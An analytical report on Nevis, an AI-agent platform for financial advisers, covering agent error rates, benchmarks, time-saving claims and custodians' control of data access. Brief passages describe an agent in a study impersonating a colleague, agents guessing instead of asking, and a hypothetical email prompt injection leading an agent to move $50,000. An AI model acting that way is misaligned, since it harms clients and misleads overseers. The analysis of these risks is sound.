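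Nevis tested the models on synthetic data, which are invented cases that imitate advisers' daily work. These protect client privacy and come with known right answers, but they may be tidier than real meetings, where people interrupt each other and use the same vague name for different accounts. Burda says Claude outperformed other models on these tests, and Anthropic cites "materially lower hallucination rates", meaning that Claude makes things up less often. Nevis hasn't published the tests or scores, and Anthropic was advertising its own product. Still, Nevis had good reason to choose an accurate model, so its choice is some evidence of Claude's accuracy.

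The models have probably changed since then, because Anthropic has released newer ones and replacing a model is usually much easier than rebuilding the software around it. Neither Stanciuc nor Almazora names a current model in their reports on the October round.

### Compounding error

Even an accurate model makes occasional mistakes, and longer tasks give it more chances to make one. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For twenty steps at 99% each, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one application in five would contain an error.

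| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

To get 99% of 20-step applications right, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time, or fail once in 2,000 attempts.

Independence means that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the others, which is rarely true. A bad recording, for example, can spoil several fields at once. If each of 20 steps fails in 1% of runs, the share of perfect runs could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 80% if no two steps ever fail in the same run, and 99% if all the steps always fail together. Assuming independence gives 82%, which is close to the bottom of that range.

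Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested the formula by giving 19 models simulated business software and asking them to complete single subtasks and chains of up to 20 connected ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models in Anthropic's story about Nevis, passed 63.6% of these chains, though its uncertainty range overlaps with GPT-5.5's. Across all models, the success rate on 20-subtask chains was 74%, compared with a prediction of 41%, after excluding chains from two environments with tasks that no model passed.

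Part of that gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, so mistakes elsewhere didn't count. They also think that a model that succeeds in the early part of an environment tends to succeed in the rest. In the same chains, only 7 of 219 failed runs ended with the agent asking for clarification or reporting that it was stuck. These tasks were solvable, so giving up would also have been wrong, but an agent that seldom asks for clarification is a poor fit for the Lowes' ownership question.

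The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that later steps work from correct information, and an early error can make that information wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate each run. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the failures, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

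The study describes one agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The study covers only failures, mostly from older systems, so it can't show how often agents go wrong. But it suggests that an agent might still submit an application under the wrong name, "Chevonne", even with the client's passport on file.

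If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them, a step's success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a 20-step task succeeds 98% of the time. One review at the end that catches nine faulty applications in ten does about as well, but it comes too late for anything the agent can't undo, such as an email already sent to the client. It therefore makes sense to require approval just before the agent emails the client, sends them the envelope or moves money, though each approval takes up some of the time the software saved.

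Another option is to repeat each step and take a majority vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors (2025)* describes a system that split a puzzle into single moves and chose each one by a vote among repeated model calls. If three independent attempts are each right 99% of the time, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time, and a sequence of 20 such steps succeeds 99.4% of the time. Voting works well for random slips, but it wouldn't catch the error about the roof, because all three attempts would read "$15,000" in the same transcript. Catching that error takes someone with separate information, in this case Siobhan.

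### Agents on office and finance benchmarks

Public benchmarks give a rough idea of how well agents handle this kind of work. They test models in general-purpose setups, whereas Nevis can tune its software for a few workflows that it runs repeatedly. Its software may therefore do better than the scores suggest, although its customers' data is probably messier than the benchmarks' data.

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the approval problem. Its 50 tasks are based on a payments company's procedures, with 789 documents, some of them out of date, and 601 software tools. An agent has to question a simulated customer, find the current rules and get approval for specific terms before acting, then get approval again if the terms change. Claude Opus 5 completed 64.0% of the tasks without breaking a rule, and GPT-6 Sol completed 61.3%. These tasks are harder than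 opening a joint account, since the reference solutions average 112 tool calls.

Opus 5 broke a process or protection rule in only 2 of its 50 runs. In most of its failures, it left a request unfinished or completed it incorrectly, which may be less dangerous than making an unauthorised payment but still leaves someone with work to do. GPT-6 Sol succeeded on all three attempts at 40.0% of the tasks. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, that figure would be 0.613³, or 23%. So the model handles some tasks fairly reliably and others badly, and an advisory firm could test each workflow separately and automate only those the model handles reliably.

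Another of their experiments supports the idea of a shared client record. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model, succeeded 43.3% of the time when it had to find all the information itself. Giving the model the right policy documents raised its success rate to 50.0%, and giving it everything the customer knew at the start raised the rate to 70.0%. If the same holds for advisory work, Nevis could gain a lot from a complete client record, even without a better model.

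Scores on professional finance work were much lower earlier in the year. *BankerToolBench (2026)* tests models on investment banking tasks, and the best model, GPT-5.4, did acceptable work on 16% of them. *APEX-Agents (2026)* has 480 tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers, and the top scores were 27.3% in banking, 22.7% in consulting and 25.9% in law. Newer models would almost certainly do better on both. The tasks are also more like building a financial plan, which Swan says advisers do with Nevis, than filling in an application.

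*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, describes a small test that is the most similar to an advisory office. Milsom created 12 tasks for an assistant with a CRM, file storage and office chat, such as calculating a client's net worth and sending it to a colleague. The agent had more trouble finding files, saving its work in the right place and delivering it than with the arithmetic. Each task had a brief version and one that spelled out file locations and formats, and the agent generally did better with the detailed version. That favours products that give an agent a narrow job inside a fixed workflow. Account opening suits that design better than most of an adviser's work because it has standard forms and a known sequence.

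## Does it save advisers time, and would saved time mean more clients?

Nevis probably does save its users some time, because much of the work it takes over is note-writing and form-filling that software now does well. How much is unclear, because Nevis has published several estimates without explaining how it reached them. A bolder claim, that saving about five hours a week could help an adviser go from 100 clients to more than 200, is easier to check, and simple arithmetic shows that it doesn't hold.

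### Nevis's estimates

| Date | Claim | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Advisers spend "as much as 80%" of their time on administration | Nevis |
| Undated, probably around the start of 2026 | Nevis "expects" the average adviser to save more than five hours a week and, over time, to go from 100 to more than 200 clients | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Advisers can save up to 10 hours a week | Stanciuc, Almazora |
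| October 2026 | Advisers hold 30% more meetings with prospective clients | Stanciuc, Almazora |
| October 2026 | Advisers can open accounts in days instead of weeks | Almazora |

In the headline of Anthropic's customer story, the five hours are "saved", but in the text Nevis only expects advisers to save them. Most of the customers in the story also talk about the future. Dave Breslin of GC Wealth expects Nevis to eliminate thousands of hours of manual work, and Michael Dodds of Dodds Wealth says it "is fixing" the firm's data entry. Only an adviser at United Capital describes a change that has already happened. Finishing a meeting at 7 p.m. used to mean getting home after 8 p.m., but now the notes and recap email are ready straight away. Getting home earlier is a real benefit to the adviser, but it doesn't add clients.

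Dodds reports that each adviser at the firm spends one to two hours a day entering data into the CRM, and each member of the operations team spends two to three hours a day copying it into the custodian's platform. Over a five-day week, that is 5 to 10 hours per adviser and 10 to 15 hours per operations employee. Nevis's estimates are therefore believable for a firm with that much retyping, if the software eliminates nearly all of it. A firm whose systems already share data well would save less.

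"Up to 10 hours" is not necessarily an improvement on "more than five", because it is a maximum rather than an average. It would still be true if one adviser saved ten hours and all the others saved one.

The 30% increase in prospect meetings is probably small in absolute terms. Michael Kitces of Kitces.com said on the custodian TradePMR's podcast (2025) that even productive advisers may hold only one or two such meetings a week. A 30% increase would then mean one more meeting every two to three weeks.

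Nevis hasn't said how many advisers it studied, how it chose them, how it measured their time or whom it compared them with. The comparison matters a lot for prospect meetings because a firm that buys Nevis to grow may also be spending more on marketing, and its advisers might have held 30% more meetings anyway. The right comparison is also changing as other AI tools spread, since an adviser who already has a notetaker has less time left to save. J.D. Power found that 42% of independent advisers were actively using AI in 2026, up from 19% a year earlier, according to Digital Wealth News' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 7/13/26)* (2026).

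### Do advisers spend 80% of their time on administration?

Nevis's figure for administration is almost certainly wrong, unless "administration" means nearly everything an adviser does outside client meetings. Nevis gave no source for the figure in its December 2025 press release. The release's only footnote supports a different claim, about the growing number of wealthy households.

The best evidence on advisers' time comes from Kitces Research, the survey arm of Kitces.com. Tenenbaum, its director of adviser research, reports that the typical senior adviser spends 17% of the week in client meetings, compared with 24% on teams that bring in more than $1 million a year per adviser. More than 600 independent advisers completed the 2024 questionnaire behind these figures, according to *Advisor Productivity Trends And Best Practices*, the announcement of a webinar about the results.

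An earlier Kitces Research survey of more than 1,000 advisers, which ThinkAdvisor's *Kitces* (2019) covered at the time, has a fuller breakdown of the rest of the week:

| Activity | Hours a week | Share of total | Is it administration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting existing clients | 8.8 | 17% | No |
| Preparing for those meetings | 5.3 | 10% | Partly |
| Financial planning and other analysis | 6.6 | 12% | No |
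| Client service and follow-up | 6.0 | 11% | Partly |
| Finding and meeting new clients | 9.0 | 17% | No |
| Managing investments | 5.5 | 10% | No |
| Administrative tasks | 4.2 | 8% | Yes |
| Professional development | 3.2 | 6% | No |
| Management and other duties | 4.7 | 9% | Mostly no |

If all meeting preparation and client service count as administration, the total is 15.5 hours, or 29%. To reach 80%, Nevis would also have to count financial planning, investment research and finding new clients, which are most of what an advisory firm exists to do.

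The hours in the table add up to 53 a week, although the same advisers said they worked 43. They overestimated some activities or counted some work twice. The 10-hour difference is as large as the biggest saving Nevis claims. Self-reported hours are too imprecise to show whether an adviser saves two hours or five.

InvestmentNews' *How does your schedule stack up against a typical advisor?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate survey by FUSE Research Network. Client meetings took 22% of advisers' time, client service 18%, investment management 15% and financial planning 13%, leaving 32% for everything else. Even if client service and everything else were all administration, they would total only 50%.

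The 80% figure may have begun as a loose reading of this kind of research. In Financial Advisor IQ's *Advisors Spend Less Than 20% of Their Time Meeting Clients, Study Claims*, Kitces himself describes what happens "if 80% of advisors' time" goes to back-office and administrative tasks. There is no evidence that Nevis took its number from the article, but the article also counts time outside meetings as administration.

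In a 2023 Kitces Research survey, the typical senior adviser spent 2.8 hours a week on purely administrative tasks. Software that eliminated all of them would still save less than five hours, so the rest of Nevis's saving has to come from meeting preparation, follow-up and client service. Nevis does claim to help with these tasks, but they involve more judgement than typing an address, and an adviser will want to check the results.

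### From 100 clients to 200

Suppose an adviser works 40 hours a week for 100 clients. If software saves *s* hours a week, each client takes (40 − *s*)/100 hours, so the adviser can serve 4,000/(40 − *s*) clients in the same 40 hours. Saving five hours a week allows about 114 clients, and saving ten allows about 133. To serve 200 clients, the adviser would have to save 20 hours a week.

This calculation assumes that the adviser still works 40 hours, spends all the saved time on new clients and finds enough of them. It also assumes that new clients need as much attention as old ones, and that all of an adviser's work grows in proportion to the number of clients. The last assumption is too strict, because an adviser with 200 clients doesn't need twice as much professional development as one with 100.

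If only *V* hours of the week grow with the number of clients, and the software saves *s* of those hours, the adviser can serve 100*V*/(*V* − *s*) clients:

| Hours a week that grow with client numbers | Clients after saving 5 hours | Clients after saving 10 hours | Saving needed to reach 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 114 | 133 | 20 hours |
| 30 | 120 | 150 | 15 hours |
| 20 | 133 | 200 | 10 hours |

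The bottom row is the most favourable to Nevis and has some support, since direct work for existing clients made up about half of the hours in the older Kitces survey. But roughly 6.6 of those 20 hours are client meetings, which Nevis doesn't shorten, so saving ten hours would mean cutting the other 13.4 by three-quarters. The adviser would also have to find and sign up another 100 clients without spending more time on marketing.

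If saving five hours a week let an adviser go from 100 clients to 200, the work for the first 100 would have to take only ten hours a week before the saving and five after it. Client meetings alone take longer than that. Anthropic writes that the doubling should happen "over time", so Nevis may expect the savings to grow well beyond five hours. If so, it would be better to state the expected saving.

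Separate figures give a similar result. Tenenbaum reports that a typical team spends 21 hours a year on each client after the first year. Saving five hours a week would free about 250 hours a year, enough for 12 more clients. The team spends 62 hours on each client who pays $40,000 or more a year, so the same saving would cover only four of them. Several of Nevis's customers serve very rich families and are closer to the second case.

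The starting point of 100 clients is also high for the large firms that Nevis mostly sells to. Kitces's *Future24 Handout* (2024) gives an average of 84 clients per professional at solo firms and 46 at firms with more than $10 million in revenue. Professionals here include portfolio managers, so the number per adviser is somewhat higher. Still, an average large firm could double its clients per professional to 92 and have fewer than Nevis's starting point.

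Demand and advisers' own preferences also limit how many clients they take on. Kitces told TradePMR that he would find time to see more prospects if somebody gave him a line of them, but that most advisers "don't have a waiting line out the door". He puts about 45% of advisers in a "lifestyle" group that stops adding clients after reaching a comfortable size. If the adviser shortage McKinsey projects arrives, finding clients will get easier, but many advisers may still prefer shorter days to more clients.

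Fidelity is more optimistic, claiming that moving five hours a week to client and prospect work could bring in as much as $270,000 a year per adviser, according to InvestmentNews' *How advisors can reclaim time to drive revenue by $270K* (2025). At a 1% fee, that requires $27 million in new assets, or 27 clients with $1 million each. At 21 hours per client, those clients would take 567 hours a year, more than twice the time saved. Support staff could do some of the work, and a few much richer clients would take less time, so $270,000 isn't impossible, but it is an upper limit and a firm can't infer much from it about what to expect.

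### The case for hiring an assistant instead

The most detailed criticism of Nevis's promise is in Henry-Moreland and Kitces' January 2026 column, *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*. They agree that a few hours a week could be valuable. The difference in meeting time between advisers with more than $1 million in revenue and everyone else is only about three hours a week. Because each meeting also needs preparation and follow-up, they estimate that adding one two-hour meeting takes five to six hours, about what Nevis says it saves. But they doubt whether advisers get those hours back.

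Their first reason is that software takes time to use. An adviser with a notetaker no longer types up the meeting, but has to check that the summary, tasks and draft email match what people said. If something went wrong, the adviser has to find out why. They think this is less annoying than the old method but may not free enough time for another meeting.

How much time the software saves depends on how long its work takes to check and repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser has nine client meetings a week and the software does an hour of the adviser's work for each. If checking takes 15 minutes and one result in ten needs an hour of repair, the adviser saves 60 − 15 − 6 = 39 minutes per meeting, or nearly six hours a week. If checking takes 35 minutes and one result in four needs an hour of repair, the saving falls to 10 minutes per meeting, or an hour and a half a week. Both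 outcomes are plausible for software that does the same tasks, so a firm needs to know how accurate Nevis is before it can estimate the time saved.

Their second reason is that advisers gain more from handing work to staff, because an assistant takes over the whole task, including any struggle with the software. Nevis could still help each assistant support more clients, so a growing firm could wait longer before hiring another. Henry-Moreland and Kitces conclude that the main benefit is lower overhead, perhaps 5% of a firm's revenue, and that these savings are naturally limited in a way that extra revenue is not. In InvestmentNews in November, they also raised doubts about the size of the market.

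A 5% saving is still a lot of money for a small firm. The average advisory firm for individuals takes in about $4.2 million a year at a 1% fee, so it would save $210,000. Kitces Research puts the full cost of a client service assistant at around $70,000, so the saving would cover three assistants at a firm with eight employees. Going by Dodds's figures, most of the time saved would probably be support staff's, since the firm's operations employees spend more time on data entry than its advisers do.

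Kitces has interests on both sides of this question, though they don't make his argument wrong. The author note in InvestmentNews' *Nevis raises $35 million to eliminate advisors' admin work* (2026), a reprint of the column, lists him as head of planning strategy at Focus Partners Wealth, part of the group that became a Nevis customer nine months after the column first appeared. It also lists him as a co-founder of New Planner Recruiting, a recruiting business that benefits when advisers hire.

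Tenenbaum's survey data support the argument only weakly. He found little relationship between a firm's investment in technology and its revenue per adviser. The median solo adviser with support staff brought in more than $500,000, compared with $182,500 for one without. Solo advisers with no support spent 10% of their week in client meetings, compared with 15% for advisers with one additional team member and 20% for those with two support staff.

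These are comparisons between different advisers at one point in time. Hiring an assistant may raise an adviser's revenue, but an adviser with $500,000 in revenue can also afford an assistant more easily than one with $182,500. The data on software have the same problem. In Kitces Research's figures for solo advisers without staff, those who used none of four kinds of time-saving tools spent 2.3% of their week on administration, while those who used at least one spent about 10%. The software is unlikely to have caused that difference. Advisers with more paperwork probably had more reason to buy it, although advisers with no tools and those with several had similar experience and client numbers.

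Efficient software can also lead advisers to do more for each client. *Key Takeaways from the March 2025 Kitces Report* (2025), by the planning software company RightCapital, quotes Kitces Research's finding that RightCapital users tended to produce more extensive financial plans but took a median of 18 hours to build and implement one, the same as users of rival products. RightCapital presents this as proof of efficiency, and it may be, but those advisers gained no extra time for new clients.

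### Are agents more like software or like staff?

Swan's answer to this kind of criticism, as he told Stanciuc, is that "Nevis agents finish the work". If an agent can prepare an account application, send it out, chase the missing signature and deal with the custodian's corrections, the adviser has delegated the whole job. The Kitces productivity survey dates from 2024, when almost no adviser had software like that, so it is good evidence about scheduling tools and early notetakers but poor evidence about agents in late 2026.

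An adviser also has to train a new human assistant, answer their questions and review their work, though less closely as the assistant proves reliable. A firm could treat an AI agent the same way, easing its review one workflow at a time. In Kitces Research's own figures, a solo adviser's first support hire reduces the adviser's administrative time by only about half an hour a week, from 8.6% to 7.4% of the working week.

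A good assistant knows when to ask, but agents seldom asked in the failed runs that Wan and colleagues examined. When an agent guesses instead, someone else has to check its work. Nevis's agents will resemble staff only if advisers can leave most of what the agents produce unread, and the adviser at United Capital still reviews the recap emails.

A large customer such as Focus could settle much of this by experiment. It could give Nevis to randomly chosen offices first and compare them with offices still waiting. It would need to record how advisers and support staff spend their time, including time spent checking and correcting the agents' work. A third group of offices could get an extra assistant instead of Nevis, which would test Kitces's argument directly. After a year, Focus could compare clients per employee across the groups.

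The experiment would need about 100 advisers in each group to detect a two-hour difference in weekly paperwork, if the hours advisers spend on it have a standard deviation of five. That number comes from a common rule of thumb (16 × 5²/2²), which gives an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Assigning whole offices would take more advisers, because colleagues tend to work in similar ways, but Focus has enough.

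### Focus's trial of Jump

Focus has already run a smaller trial of Jump, a rival AI tool that began as a notetaker. Forty advisers used it for eight weeks. In an internal survey that Cohen describes, they reported spending 70% less time on meeting preparation, notes and follow-up. In January 2026, Focus began giving Jump to 800 advisers.

The 70% figure looks too high. Henry-Moreland and Kitces put preparation and follow-up at around two hours per client meeting. For an adviser with nine meetings a week, that is 18 hours, and a 70% cut would save 12.6 hours. A notetaker alone would then save more time than the most Nevis claims for its whole platform. Either Focus's advisers were already spending much less than two hours per meeting on this work, or they overestimated the improvement. Digital Wealth News reports similar evidence from Advisor360°, which claims a 60% cut in preparation time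 from its own live tests.

Focus's decision to extend Jump to 800 advisers is more convincing than the survey, because Focus had to pay for it and could have backed out after the trial. It also makes Nevis's job harder, since many Focus advisers will already have the easiest savings from Jump when Nevis arrives. Nevis should get credit only for any further savings.

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that AI made them 19% slower, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, the results in early 2026 suggested a real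 speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because so many developers refused to work without AI. Programming is different from advising, and the models have improved a lot since the 2025 study, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to measure advisers' time savings directly.

### Controlled studies of office work

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), the largest randomised study of office work, is less discouraging. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months, randomly choosing who got an AI assistant built into the email, meeting and writing programs the workers already used. About 80% of those offered the assistant used it, and in the second half of the study these users spent two fewer hours a week on email. They also worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of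 work people did, which fits the United Capital adviser who got home earlier.

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) is closer to Nevis's market, because financial advisers were one of the 11 occupations it covered. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Time savings averaged about 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, and they ruled out effects on pay or recorded hours larger than 1%. The study wasn't a randomised experiment. It also concerned chatbots that left people to do most of the work themselves, so an agent that opens accounts should save more time.

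The most encouraging result for Nevis comes from accounting. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't, and had moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality. But by the same arithmetic as before, freeing 8.5% of a week makes room for only about 9% more clients. AI may have helped in ways the time figures miss, such as making each task quicker. Busy accountants with many clients were probably also the first to adopt it.

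## Who controls the accounts and data that Nevis needs?

Custodians and software companies control most of the accounts and data that Nevis needs. Even if an advisory firm buys Nevis and the firm's clients agree to its use, Nevis's agents can't open an account at Schwab or update a CRM unless the company that runs the system lets them in. There is no public evidence that any of these companies has refused Nevis access or charged it for access. In autumn 2026, though, Schwab described its blocks on outside AI agents, the software company Orion introduced a fee for using its data, and Missouri banned one way of getting into clients' accounts.

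### Four ways into another company's system

Business programs usually connect through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A CRM's API might let outside software look up a client's address or add a task. The CRM company gives the vendor a key, which works like a password for software, and decides which requests the key covers. Some keys let the vendor read records but not change them. The CRM company can cancel the key whenever its contract allows, and the advisory firm can withdraw its own permission.

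A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server does a similar job for AI. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The server sends the language model a list of tools, such as "get account balance", and the model picks the ones it needs. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) explains that the connected system determines what the AI can reach. If a custodian leaves "transfer money" off the list, the model can't transfer money through that server, even if someone tells it to. The custodian can also remove a tool later or close the connection.

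File feeds are older and simpler. The custodian regularly sends the vendor a file of clients' holdings and transactions, often once a day. That is enough for a performance report, but the balances may be out of date by the afternoon, and the vendor can't open an account through a one-way feed. If the custodian stops sending files, the vendor still has the old ones, but they become less useful every day.

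The fourth way is to log in with the account holder's username and password and use the website as they would. This needs no agreement with the company that runs the site, so vendors have used it where no API was available. The account holder can end the access by changing the password, and the company can detect and block the login. Fidelity began blocking such systems in 2024, and Schwab asked clients to reset their login details in November 2025, according to *Missouri bans advisors from using credential sharing to manage 401(k)s* (Cohen, 2026).

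Nevis hasn't published which method it uses for each system. If it lost its connection to a custodian, its agents could still prepare an application, but an employee would have to type it into the custodian's portal, and customers pay Nevis largely to avoid that typing.

### What Schwab blocks

Schwab invested in Nevis in the same month that, according to Stanciuc, Schwab said it was blocking outside agents from moving client money. One of those agents is Muse, which Meta unveiled in September 2026. Stanciuc's description treats two restrictions as one. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, explained them both on a call with investors on 15 October.

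Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as a client, whatever they plan to do once inside. It also lets some language models connect through channels it controls, but "We do not allow them to move money", Wurster said. The quotation comes from Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*. The rules therefore depend on who is connecting and how:

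| Who is connecting | Way in | What Schwab allows |
|---|---|---|
| An outside agent such as Muse, for an investor | The investor's username and password | Nothing, because Schwab blocks the login |
| An AI model that an investor has connected | Schwab's MCP server or APIs | Balances, research and, for some clients, trading, but no money movement |
| Anthropic's Claude, for an adviser | Schwab's approved connection | Reading data only |
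| An approved software vendor, for an adviser | APIs, daily files, trading links | For some vendors, opening accounts and moving money |

The MCP pilot in the second row is still at an early stage. EconoTimes reports that it began with traders and a single AI model, and that Schwab plans to add more clients and models in the coming months.

An approved vendor working for an adviser is clearly treated differently from Muse. Schwab tells advisers about API connections that support "digital onboarding and moving money directly within third-party applications", and its two latest updates report 16 new vendor pilots. Probably only some vendors have these connections, since Schwab still lists them elsewhere as a future upgrade. Schwab doesn't mention Nevis in its description of them.

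It is also unclear whether an approved vendor may let an AI agent use the money-movement connection by itself. When an employee clicks "transfer" in the vendor's program, a person has made the decision, but an agent could send the same request without anyone checking it. Wurster considers financial decisions without human approval too risky, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Необхідні обмеження* (2026). Schwab may therefore require a person to approve each transfer that a Nevis agent prepares.

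### The security case

Wurster mainly argues that neither Schwab nor the client can control an outside agent. He also says it is unclear who would be responsible if something went wrong, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026), a Chinese report on his Bloomberg interview.

The argument about control is strong when the agent has the client's password. Suppose Siobhan Lowe gives an agent her Schwab login so it can check whether a deposit has arrived. The login gives the agent far more power than the job needs. If the agent also reads her email, a criminal could send her a message with hidden instructions to transfer $50,000, and the agent might follow them. The same email could fool an agent with a read-only connection, but that agent couldn't send the money.

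Siobhan might also have to bear the loss. The *Security Guarantee* on Schwab's Singapore site doesn't cover losses from sharing login details or from authorising a third-party app that Schwab hasn't partnered with on its platforms. If the same terms apply in the US, Schwab's approval of a vendor affects the client's protection as well as the vendor's access.

The block affects few people so far. Wurster told advisers on 28 October that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week. He takes this as a sign that clients have little interest in letting agents handle their finances. He may be right, but clients who know Schwab blocks agents also have little reason to try.

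JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from acting for retail customers, and Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed similar limits, Cohen reports. By contrast, Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents in May 2026. These agents can trade shares and make credit card purchases without asking the customer to approve each transaction. Schwab's policy is therefore cautious but not unusual, and a stake in Nevis isn't needed to explain it.

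### A gatekeeper with a stake

Jon Beatty, who runs Schwab's business with advisers, said the investment in Nevis would help them work more efficiently and "ultimately serve more investors", Almazora reports. Schwab would benefit too, because advisers who use it as custodian usually bring it more assets when they take on more clients.

Schwab also has a commercial reason to block Muse. Its shares fell by more than 6% in one session on fears that Meta's agent would take business from financial advice firms. Blocking Muse may protect clients as well as shield Schwab from a competitor, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

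Schwab's stake in Nevis means it gains if Nevis beats its rivals, which also need Schwab's permission. Schwab could give Nevis a new API several months early, approve its requests faster or let its agents take steps that other vendors' agents can't. Favouritism would be difficult to prove, because each decision might have a plausible technical reason.

There is no sign of it yet. Zeplyn already connects to Schwab's account-opening system, Advisor360° is running a pilot, and Tandems, another competitor, advertises a built-in connection to Schwab. Schwab also offers advisory firms a $4,800 credit towards business subscriptions to Claude, which can do some of the same work as Nevis.

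Schwab's financial incentive to favour Nevis is probably weak, too. Schwab hasn't disclosed how much it invested, but if it put in $20 million and Nevis doubled in value, it would gain $20 million on paper. EconoTimes puts Schwab's client assets at $13.33 trillion at the end of September. Making other software work badly for the advisers who bring in some of that money would annoy them, and a $20 million gain wouldn't justify that.

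The stake might cause Nevis more trouble with other custodians, and Stanciuc reports that Nevis plans to connect to more of them. Fidelity may hesitate to share data about its advisers and their clients with a company that Schwab partly owns. Nevis could offer contractual limits on what its shareholders see, and a customer as large as Focus could press a reluctant custodian to cooperate. The risk of being refused data is a reason for Nevis to treat all custodians alike, even if Schwab would prefer its own integration to be the best.

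Pontera, whose software lets advisers manage clients' workplace retirement accounts, accused the custodian Fidelity of anticompetitive behaviour for shutting it out. Fidelity denies that it acted to protect its own business and says clients can use a vetted group of advisers through their employers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schwab requires credential reset for some clients* (2025). Pontera treated Schwab's password resets as much less serious than Fidelity's move.

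### Orion's fee

Like custodians, Orion controls access to client data. It sells portfolio management software and owns Redtail, a CRM for advisers, so many firms keep client data in its systems. In October 2026, it introduced a "Connected Ecosystem Support Fee" for outside vendors that use this data. The fee reportedly ranges from $24,000 to $240,000 a year, and most of the vendors who spoke to the consultant Craig Iskowitz had received quotes at the top rate, according to Cohen (2026), in *Advisor360 CEO pushes back on Orion’s new data access fees for vendors*.

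Orion plans to put the money toward better integrations, including MCP access for more than 500 partners. Henry-Moreland and Kitces accept part of this argument in InvestmentNews' *Orion announces new integration fees for vendors* (2026). Secure connections cost money to build and maintain, and AI has greatly increased the number and complexity of the requests Orion receives. Competition has also pushed down what portfolio management companies can charge.

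But Orion could have raised its prices for advisory firms instead. Henry-Moreland and Kitces think Orion is using its leverage over vendors that can't do much without its data. If those vendors raise their prices, Orion's users end up paying anyway.

Milind Mehere, the chief executive of Advisor360°, doesn't expect the fee to last. "Data capture is free. Nobody can charge fees for it," he told Cohen. He says an adviser can send the client a link from Plaid or Yodlee, services that collect data from people's financial accounts, and get the information without going through Orion.

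This works for a client's account balance, which Plaid can supply, but not for the adviser's notes from last year's meeting or the list of tasks in Redtail. It may not be free either, since JPMorgan has reached deals to charge Plaid and Yodlee for customer data. Mehere's other argument, that the data belongs to the adviser, doesn't settle much, because Orion agrees that "Firms own their data" but still charges vendors for the connection.

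Advisor360°'s licence also bars users from using its resources "in connection with any artificial intelligence input or output services". Read literally, this clause could stop an advisory firm from passing data from Advisor360° to Nevis, even for a fee, unless Advisor360° and Nevis made a separate agreement.

Orion's fee costs vendors with few customers much more per customer. Reed Colley, president of Orion's technology business, says each vendor signs a single agreement that covers every firm it serves on Orion, with a price based on access and usage. The table shows the cost per customer if other platforms copied Orion's prices and the vendor spread the fees evenly over all its customers.

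| Platforms that charge | Vendor's total cost per year | Cost per customer with 20 customers | Cost per customer with 2,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24,000–$240,000 | $1,200–$12,000 | $12–$120 |
| 5 | $120,000–$1.2M | $6,000–$60,000 | $60–$600 |
| 10 | $240,000–$2.4M | $12,000–$120,000 | $120–$1,200 |

A vendor might have to pay more platforms than any one of its customers uses, because one firm keeps its records in Redtail and another in Salesforce. The gap between small and large vendors could be narrower than the table suggests if small vendors pay lower rates. With five platforms, a vendor with 20 customers would pay $6,000 per customer at the lowest rate, while a vendor with 2,000 customers would pay $600 per customer at the highest. But if most vendors get the top quote, even small ones may not receive much of a discount.

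These fees could put a start-up with 20 small customers out of business. Paying five platforms the top rate would add $60,000 to each customer's bill, more than a quarter of the $210,000 a year that the software might save an average advisory firm.

Nevis has only about 20 customers, but they are very large, and it has plenty of new funding. A $1.2 million bill would take about 5% of its annual revenue if that revenue is $25 million, or 24% if it is only $5 million. The fees would be unpleasant but affordable, and they might even help Nevis by hurting smaller competitors.

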